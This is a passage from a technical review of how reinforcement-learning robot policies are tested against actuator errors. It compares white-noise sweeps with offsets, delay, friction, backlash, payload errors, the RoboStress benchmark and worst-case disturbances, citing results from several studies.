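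Even when the bound holds, it can be loose. Suppose the linear loop with k = 0.5 starts from zero and is scored by the sum of absolute errors over 50 steps. Each push changes the sum by at most twice the push's size, so L = 100. At σ = 0.1 the bound allows a difference of 10 between the noisy and noise-free scores, but the actual difference is 4.6. In the general theory, L grows as 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. That is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so the bound is much more useful for predicting how the loss scales than how large it is. In the chaotic walking loops described earlier, a small push can affect the rest of the episode, which may make L larger still.

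Montenegro and colleagues also trained linear policies on Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah, with five runs at each of five noise variances from 0.01 to 100. The gap between the returns with and without noise grew with the variance, as the theory predicts. The best deployed policies came from intermediate variances, 1 on Swimmer and 10 on the other two. A variance of 10 is a standard deviation of 3.2, while actions in these simulators range only from −1 to 1. No usable motor has errors that large, so the noise level that works best in training doesn't indicate which level to use in testing.

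### Switching off the noise can break a constraint

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to tasks with limits on quantities such as energy use or collisions. Its algorithm, C-PG, alternates between improving the policy and adjusting a penalty weight for each limit. Under certain conditions, training with noise and then switching it off provably leads to the best deterministic policy that stays within the limits. One condition, *gradient domination*, roughly means that learning can't get stuck at a policy much worse than the best one.

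During training, C-PG compares each limit with the expected cost of the noisy policy. Switching off the noise changes both the return and this cost, which can rise. Suppose a policy always commands the maximum action of 1, and the average squared action may be at most 0.9 to prevent overheating. With noise of σ = 0.3, clipping actions at 1 reduces the average square to 0.81, which is within the limit, but without noise the average is 1 and the policy violates it.

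The cost can also fall when the noise is turned off. A policy that commands 0 has an average squared action of 0.09 under the same noise and 0 without it. If a constraint was tight in training, the deployed policy may be more cautious than necessary and give up reward.

If a cost satisfies the same continuity assumption with constant L_c, switching off the noise changes it by at most L_cσ√d. Lowering the cost limit by this amount during training would guarantee that the deployed policy satisfies the original limit. But this bound can be as loose as the one for the return, so testers will usually learn more by remeasuring every constrained cost with the noise off.

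### Does training with noise help under noise?

Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP on cart-pole for a million steps at several levels of white noise, then tested each policy at each of several levels and showed the scores as heat maps. They did this separately for noise on the dynamics, the actions and the observations.

Policies trained without injected noise nearly always scored best, even in tests with high noise. With dynamics noise, scores fell gradually as training noise increased, although policies trained with high noise did slightly better when the test noise was also high. Action noise made little difference in training or testing, apart from sharp drops in score at a few high noise levels. Any observation noise in training reduced the score to nearly zero.

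Glossop and colleagues also trained PPO with noise on the dynamics for 500,000, 1.5 million and 2 million steps. The policies trained with noise remained worse even with more training, and their small advantage at high test noise shrank. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the algorithm can't learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and the noise at the same time.

These results are better evidence about the training than about the value of noise. If a policy trained without noise scores best at a high noise level, a policy that good exists, and successful training at that level should have found one at least as good. The training objective differed slightly from the test score, which divides by episode length, but that is unlikely to explain scores near zero. The policies with those scores probably never learned the task. Testing them without noise would show this, because a policy that also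 fails without noise has a problem other than poor robustness.

PPO samples its actions during training, so every PPO policy in the grid trained with some action noise, including those in the row for training without injected action noise. Injecting more may do little except make learning harder. Cart-pole is also nearly linear when the pole is almost upright, and in the linear loop the best policy doesn't depend on the action noise. The sharp drops at a few high noise levels could come from bad training seeds, but we can't check because the heat maps show only averages.

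The supplement to the same study suggests that some kinds of difficult training help. On the quadrotor task, RAP did better than PPO under action noise and RARL did better under external forces, which are the disturbances their adversaries used in training. On cart-pole, varying the pole's length and the masses during training reduced the error under noise, even though that training included no injected noise. The table gives the average errors.

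| PPO training | No disturbance | Observation and action noise | Tapping force |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 0.18 | 2.53 | 20.6 |
| Small variation | 0.15 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| Medium variation | 0.16 | 0.63 | 2.3 |
| Large variation | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.5 |

The improvement is large and consistent under the tapping force but less certain under observation and action noise, because a few failed runs probably account for most of ordinary PPO's error of 2.53. Large variation also raised the undisturbed error by about 50 per cent, and this kind of training had no clear advantage on the quadrotor task.

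The hardware studies described earlier are more encouraging, since both Spot and the mirror controller did somewhat better after training with noise based on hardware measurements. Training with noise therefore seems most promising when the noise matches the real disturbance and that disturbance changes the best behaviour, as it does near an edge or with a noisy sensor.

A tester can check this for a particular task by training ten seeds without injected noise and ten with noise at the realistic level, then testing every policy at 0, 1 and 2 times that level. Training with noise is worthwhile if it improves the score at the realistic level, not merely if it reduces the percentage loss.

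### Tool-Hang: one attempt or eight

Noise can look harmful or harmless in the same experiment, depending on how many attempts are counted. In *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) trained a policy from human demonstrations to do Tool-Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it. Given an observation o, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and a scale σ(o) for how far the demonstrated actions are likely to be from that prediction.

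Zhou and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the predicted actions of the trained policy. In one version, the size of the noise was proportional to σ(o), and in the other it was the same in every state. They ran eight attempts from each of 100 starting states. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Noise multiplier | State-dependent noise | Fixed-scale noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
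| 0.125 | 79.4 | 78.9 |
| 0.25 | 78.6 | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 78.1 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 75.9 | 78.8 |
| 2 | 67.1 | 54.9 |

At the highest setting, success falls from 81 to 67 per cent with state-dependent noise and to 55 per cent with fixed-scale noise. But with both kinds of noise, at least one of the eight attempts succeeded from each of the 100 starting states at every nonzero setting, so both appear harmless when measured by success within eight attempts.

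That score is 100 per cent because only one of the eight attempts has to succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability 0.55, the chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.45⁸, or 99.8 per cent. That chance drops below 95 per cent only when fewer than about 31 per cent of single attempts succeed. For two attempts, the same calculation gives 80 per cent, and Zhou and colleagues measured 79. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from unlucky noise rather than from a few starting states where success is impossible.

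Measuring success within eight attempts can even make noise look beneficial. If the simulator is deterministic, the noise-free policy repeats the same episode every time it starts from a given state, so eight attempts would leave its success rate at 81 per cent of starting states, while the noisy versions reach 100 per cent. This comparison is an inference, because Zhou and colleagues report only single-attempt success for the noise-free policy.

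The two metrics suit different purposes. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether the policy could explore well enough for further reinforcement learning, which benefits from an occasional success even if most attempts fail. A test of actuator noise should use single-attempt success, because a robot that drops the tool on its first attempt may not get a second attempt.

They also tried removing the randomness from *flow policies*, which turn random numbers into actions. For three pretrained robot models, average success was 2.6, 0.1 and 2.0 percentage points higher with the average of 16 sampled action sequences than with a single sample. Each setting had only one evaluation run, and the largest gain is about the size of its standard error, so the results suggest that averaging does no harm but don't establish a benefit. Averaging could still fail in a task with two good options, such as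 passing an obstacle on the left or the right, because the average might lead straight into the obstacle.

### Why policy uncertainty is a poor model of a motor

The two kinds of noise in the Tool-Hang experiment spread the disturbance differently across the task. Suppose a robot spends half its time reaching, where an error of up to 0.3 is acceptable, and half inserting a part, where the limit is 0.05. If the demonstrators' actions varied more during the reach, noise based on σ(o) might have a standard deviation of 0.08 there and 0.02 during the insertion. Fixed noise with the same root-mean-square size would have a standard deviation of 0.058 in both phases. With one noise draw per phase, the robot would succeed 99 per cent of the time with the σ(o)-based noise and 61 per cent with the fixed noise.

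This may be why state-dependent noise did less damage at the highest setting, where the gap of 12 points is about five times its standard error. At multipliers of 0.5 and 1, scores were slightly higher with fixed-scale noise, but those differences could be due to chance. The results come from one task, so they don't show that state-dependent noise is generally safer.

A motor's error depends on things like load, speed, temperature and wear, not on how consistent the demonstrators were at that point in the task. The policy's scale is also a single number for all the joints and the whole predicted action sequence, whereas motors can differ from joint to joint. The scale and the motor error can still vary together. Zhou and colleagues found that prediction errors varied with the size of the demonstrated action, and some motors also make larger errors on larger commands.

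The same problem arises when a tester leaves SAC's sampling on and treats the result as a test of actuator noise, because SAC can learn to reduce its noise in states where errors would greatly reduce the reward.

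## Actuator errors that random noise does not represent

A policy that tolerates white noise well above the realistic level can still fail on a motor that always pushes slightly to one side. White noise pushes equally often in both directions, so the pushes partly cancel and feedback only has to correct the remainder. Real actuators also have offsets, delay, friction and gear slack. These errors either keep the same direction for a long time or depend on what the robot is doing, so they cancel much less.

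### Offset, delay and friction in the linear loop

As in the earlier example of a constant force, an offset d leaves the device at rest where the correction balances the push. There kx = d, so

x = d/k

With the gentle policy (k = 0.1) and a permitted error of 0.3, white noise of σ = 0.05 gives a spread of 0.11, well inside the limit. A constant offset of d = 0.05 moves the device to 0.5, outside the limit, and keeps it there. The policy reaches the limit at σ = 0.13 under white noise but at d = 0.03 under a constant offset, so its noise margin overstates its tolerance of an offset more than fourfold.

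In *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) remove such errors by putting the running sum of past errors described earlier in the motor controller instead of the policy. With a heavily geared motor, the joint angle differed from the simulated one by an average of 0.003 radians under this controller, compared with 0.049 under the factory controller.

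For delay, suppose the policy reacts to a position that is one step old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − kx(t−1) + σε(t)

With k = 0.5, the spread rises from 1.15σ to 1.55σ. With k = 1.5, each correction arrives too late and the swings grow by about 22 per cent per step, even without noise. If static friction makes the motor ignore every command smaller than c, the device can stick anywhere within c/k of zero.

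| Policy | White noise | Constant offset | White noise, one-step delay | Can stick at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1 | 2.29σ | 10d | 2.41σ | 10c |
| k = 0.5 | 1.15σ | 2d | 1.55σ | 2c |
| k = 1.5 | 1.15σ | 0.67d | grows without limit | 0.67c |

A delay of one step makes the policy with k = 1.5 unstable, although a white-noise sweep gives the same results for it as for the policy with k = 0.5. Longer delays eventually destabilise the other policies too. The policy with k = 0.5 stays stable with a delay of two steps but not three, while the gentle policy stays stable with delays of up to 15 steps.

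A payload acts like an offset that changes with posture. A 1 kg payload held half a metre from a joint produces a torque of 4.9 N·m when the arm is horizontal and none when it hangs straight down. If the joint's inner controller has a stiffness of 50 N·m per radian, the horizontal arm sags by about 0.1 radians, and averaging over time does not remove the sag.

In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the friction problem on a real six-legged robot. They trained its policy in simulation with random variation in motor inertia, speed-dependent friction and controller gains. The robot could walk backwards but fell when it walked forwards. They then trained with a motor model learned from recordings of the backward walk, which gave stable walking on flat ground but not on stairs. The robot performed well on both only after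 they included static friction in the simulated variation. They varied fixed motor properties rather than adding noise to actions, but the result shows that training with random variation doesn't necessarily make a policy robust to an error that the variation leaves out.

### Five disturbance shapes on cart-pole

In their cart-pole study, Glossop and colleagues compared white noise on the actions with four disturbances of fixed shape. A step disturbance begins two control steps into the episode and stays on. An impulse begins at the same time but lasts two control steps. A sawtooth wave repeatedly rises to its peak and drops back at once, and a triangle wave falls as gradually as it rises.

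| Disturbance to the action | Result |
|---|---|
| White noise | RAP slightly ahead, all four algorithms do well |
| Step | PPO best overall; SAC slightly better for small steps, but fails early |
| Impulse | SAC, PPO and RARL withstand larger impulses than RAP |
| Sawtooth | PPO best, SAC weakest |
| Triangle | Same order as for the sawtooth, slightly lower scores |

RAP ranks first under white noise and last under impulses, although both disturbances perturb the action, as RAP's adversaries do during training. If the waves start from zero, as their description suggests, their average is half their peak, so they include a constant push. This may be why PPO leads under both waves as well as under the step.

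The order is weak evidence about the algorithms. The fixed shapes contain no randomness and the tests use only one starting state, so each point on those curves may come from a single run. RAP's lead under white noise was also small. The results do support the conclusion that a ranking under white noise can't substitute for a ranking under other disturbances.

Glossop and colleagues expected impulses to be easier than steps because the push soon ends, but scores fell just as dramatically. The linear loop suggests a reason. With k = 0.5, a push of size A moves the device to 1.5A within two steps, and a permanent push moves it only to 2A. If 1.5A is already outside the recoverable region, the device won't recover when the push stops. Over 250 steps, an impulse of 1 N has a root-mean-square size of only 0.09 N, so root-mean-square size is a poor predictor of the harm a disturbance does.

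### RoboStress: errors modelled joint by joint

*Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboStress, a simulated benchmark for systematic actuator errors. It tests *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The policy commands a small movement of the robot's hand 20 times a second. An inner controller converts each command into torques for seven joints and recalculates them every 2 milliseconds. RoboStress adds four errors to this process.

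Friction opposes the motion and is greatest near standstill. For a joint turning at speed ω, the friction torque is

−sgn(ω)[F_c + (F_s − F_c)e^(−(ω/ω_s)²)] − bω

where F_s is the friction near standstill, F_c is the constant part at higher speeds, ω_s sets how quickly one gives way to the other, and b is the part that grows with speed. With the benchmark's nominal values for the four joints nearest the base, friction is about 3.5 N·m near standstill and 2.3 N·m at 0.5 radians per second. Small, slow corrections therefore suffer most.

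The second error is in gravity compensation. The inner controller adds a torque, computed from estimated masses, to hold the arm up, and RoboStress adds an error equal to a fixed fraction of that torque. The error is largest when the arm is stretched out and doesn't depend on how the arm reached that position.

The error from backlash depends on the motor's earlier motion. Backlash comes from a gap between gear teeth, which RoboStress models with a half-width B. After the motor reverses, it has to turn through 2B before the arm moves.

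Compliance is the flexing of a joint under load. The model treats the joint as a damped spring with inertia, so the deflection lags behind a sudden change in load and can overshoot.

Friction and the gravity error are added as torques after the inner controller calculates its command. Backlash and compliance shift the joint's position just before the simulator computes the next physics step. The load that bends the joint includes the friction and gravity errors, so the errors interact. An error at one joint also affects the others through the arm's mechanics.

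Seven scenarios make some of these errors worse and leave the rest at nominal values. At the full setting, friction doubles, the gravity error quadruples to between 20 and 40 per cent, backlash grows fifteenfold to about 1 degree in either direction, and stiffness falls to a fifth. The table shows success rates for two pretrained models, π0.5 and π0, with no special training for robustness. The last column shows the difference between π0's commanded and executed movements, as a percentage of the command.

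| Scenario | What gets worse | π0.5 success | π0 success | π0 execution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | All four errors switched off | 97.0 | 91.1 | 23.4 |
| Heavy Payload | Gravity error and compliance, while holding an object | 44.1 | 42.3 | 48.6 |
| Thermal Drift-Stribeck | Friction, rising during the episode | 54.1 | 46.1 | 47.5 |
| Thermal Drift-Backlash | Backlash, rising during the episode | 83.4 | 75.5 | 46.1 |
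| Aged Transmission | Friction and backlash | 33.2 | 26.8 | 38.7 |
| Aged Joint-Uniform | Friction, backlash and compliance, all joints | 29.5 | 23.0 | 48.2 |
| Aged Joint-Shoulder | The same, three joints near the base | 43.9 | 34.5 | 56.3 |
| Aged Joint-Elbow | The same, elbow only | 55.6 | 43.9 | 47.0 |

Aged Transmission has the smallest execution error of the seven scenarios, but π0 succeeds in only 27 per cent of its episodes. Thermal Drift-Backlash has a larger error, but π0 succeeds in 76 per cent. Each rate covers 2,400 episodes, so chance can't explain this gap. A tester who matched σ to the size of the execution error would wrongly rank Aged Transmission as the easier of the two.

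When Lee and colleagues tested each error alone at its full setting, π0 succeeded in 21 per cent of episodes with the gravity error, 37 with friction, 68 with backlash and 74 with compliance. These rates depend heavily on the chosen severity. The wear settings multiply nominal values by round factors, so they are better treated as stress tests than as forecasts of how an old robot would perform.

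### The objections to noise on hand commands

Lee and colleagues object to benchmarks that add noise to the commanded movement of the hand, because such noise doesn't depend on the robot's state or recent motion, whereas friction and backlash do. The noise also hides which joint an error comes from. At the full setting, 0.75 degrees of backlash in a base joint 0.7 m from the hand moves the hand by 9 mm, while 1.1 degrees in a wrist joint 0.1 m from the hand moves it by 2 mm. Adding noise at each joint would address the second objection, but the noise still wouldn't depend on the robot's motion.

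To check the payload model against hardware, the researchers replayed a recorded movement three times on a real arm carrying a bowl with 1 kg of weights. They adjusted the model to match the measured deviations, then compared it with Gaussian action noise in simulation. The payload model reproduced the rise in deviation after the robot grasped the bowl, and it matched the real profile more closely overall than the Gaussian noise did. The comparison favored the payload model, because they had fitted it to these measurements but taken the Gaussian noise level from another study. However, Gaussian noise with a constant σ would not reproduce the rise at grasping at any noise level.

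Training with random noise didn't reliably prepare the models for these errors either. Lee and colleagues trained both models further with Gaussian noise on the hand commands. Average success across the seven scenarios rose from 49.1 to 51.0 per cent for π0.5 and fell from 41.7 to 39.8 per cent for π0.

Their remedy measures the difference between commanded and executed motion while the robot works, and updates the policy so that later commands account for it. This can work only for errors that persist or recur, because one draw of white noise contains no information about the next. In simulation, the remedy raised average success by 7.5 points for π0.5 and 2.5 points for π0.

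They also tested two physical arms of the same model, one new and one used for a year, on three pick-and-place tasks and one drawer-opening task. Each average covers 100 episodes.

| Arm and model | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| New arm, π0.5 | 43% | 76% |
| New arm, π0 | 40% | 72% |
| Used arm, π0.5 | 43% | 74% |
| Used arm, π0 | 38% | 71% |

The gains of more than 30 points suggest that a large part of the real execution error was predictable. They are also far larger than the gains in simulation, so the benchmark probably doesn't reproduce the mix of errors on these arms. A year of use made little difference. The execution error was 33 per cent on the new arm and 35 per cent on the used one, and success without adaptation was almost the same. But Lee and colleagues had trained each policy on demonstrations from the arm it controlled, so it may already have learned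 to compensate for some of that arm's faults.

### The case for random noise

A model like RoboStress needs dozens of parameters for a single arm, and wrong values can mislead as much as a wrong σ. Random noise needs only one number and no hardware model. With a stored random seed, another tester can repeat the test exactly, on any robot and in any simulator. Random noise is also a useful first screen, since a policy that fails under mild noise is unlikely to work well on a real motor.

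A constant offset is as easy to add as random noise, so the argument from convenience also covers some systematic errors. *HiLo* (2025), which trains a humanoid to copy human movement, uses "only a few lines of code" to apply a new random torque at every simulation step and a separate offset that stays fixed for the episode. This approach leaves out the slower response of motors under high load. But a basic delay only requires the code to store a command and send it a few steps later, so convenience is a poor reason to test with white noise alone.

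### Random and worst-case disturbances

White noise is also mild because it is spread across all directions. On a robot with d motors, the noise vector has a length of about σ√d, but its component along any one direction has a standard deviation of only σ. If only one combination of motor errors tips the robot over, most of the noise is harmless. A *worst-case disturbance*, chosen to do as much damage as possible within a size limit, can put its full length in the harmful direction. With eight motors and a disturbance as long as the noise vector, that is about 2.8 times the noise's standard deviation in that direction in a single step.

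Adversarial errors can also be timed to do the most damage. In the linear loop with k = 0.5, the most damaging sequence of pushes of size σ is a constant offset, which moves the device to 2σ. With k = 1.5, the most damaging sequence changes sign at every step and also produces an error of 2σ, three times the error from a constant push. Testing only constant offsets would miss this weakness.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared random and worst-case disturbances to a policy's actions. Both kinds had the same limit on every action component, between 0.15 and 0.2 for actions ranging from −1 to 1. One random test drew each component of the disturbance uniformly within the limit. Another set each component to the positive or negative limit at random, so the disturbance was always as large as allowed. The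 worst-case test chose the disturbance that minimised a learned estimate of future reward, which assumed that the attack would continue. The table gives returns for ordinary TD3 policies.

| Task | None | Random, uniform | Random, full size | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 | 5447 | 4656 | 719 |
| Walker2d | 3953 | 3925 | 3581 | 740 |
| Hopper | 3155 | 2145 | 2134 | 621 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 | 8985 | 7661 | 2941 |

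The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because the uniform draws are smaller on average. On Ant, a full-size random disturbance reduces the return by 16 per cent, and a planned one reduces it by 87 per cent. The worst-case return could be even lower, since the attack relies on a learned estimate.

The ranking of training methods can also change between random and worst-case tests. On Ant, ordinary TD3 scored higher than TD3 trained with random action noise in both random tests, but lower in the worst-case test (719 against 2130). These differences are at most about two standard errors, so the reversal is only suggestive.

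*Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger reversal. The tests multiplied each motor's command by a factor that stayed fixed for the whole episode, between 0.7 and 1.3 on HalfCheetah. This is a gain error, such as a weak motor might have, rather than white noise. The paper compares three offline methods, which learn only from recorded data, with three online methods, which learn by acting in the simulator.

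| HalfCheetah, average return | No error | Random factors | Worst factors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline methods | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| Online methods | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |

The offline methods outperformed the others when the factors were random, but did far worse with the most harmful factors. The search could push every factor to its limit, so the most harmful factors were also larger than typical random ones. Still, six fixed factors were enough to stop the offline policies almost completely, without an attack that changed at each step.

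Real actuator faults, such as a worn gearbox, aren't chosen to exploit a policy's weaknesses, so a policy that fails a worst-case test may still work on the robot. If it passes, and the search for worst-case errors was thorough, it should also cope with offsets, friction and other errors within the same limit. In a noise sweep, by contrast, failure at the realistic noise level is a serious warning, but a pass is little evidence that the policy can handle errors other than random noise.

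### Companion tests

The motor log used to estimate σ also provides the sizes of several other errors to test. In the earlier fit, b₀ is the offset and b₁ is the gain error, and the shift that aligns commands with movements is the delay. As in a noise sweep, the tester can then increase each error until the policy no longer meets its requirement. For example, *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) lowers the joint stiffness of a four-legged robot until the robot can't stay balanced for 10 seconds. The tester can also keep the size fixed and vary the direction. *Dynamic Bipedal Maneuvers through Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies a constant 35 N force in a new random direction in each of 1,000 simulated turns.

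| Test | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Constant offset on each motor, in both directions | A lasting error that the policy never removes |
| Commands delayed by one, two and three control steps | Growing swings from corrections that are too strong |
| Each motor weakened in turn, then all together | Drifting to one side, or too little strength to recover |
| Static friction and backlash | Stopping short of the goal, or moving back and forth around it |
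| Added payload, in several postures | Sagging, and missed grasps or placements |
| Short push at different moments in the task | States from which the policy can't recover |
| Search for the worst combination of offsets and gain errors | A weakness that random draws rarely hit |

Most of these tests need fewer episodes than a noise sweep because the disturbance is the same every time, but the starting states have to vary. The tester should run the friction test both with and without realistic noise, since noise can shake a stuck joint loose and hide the problem.
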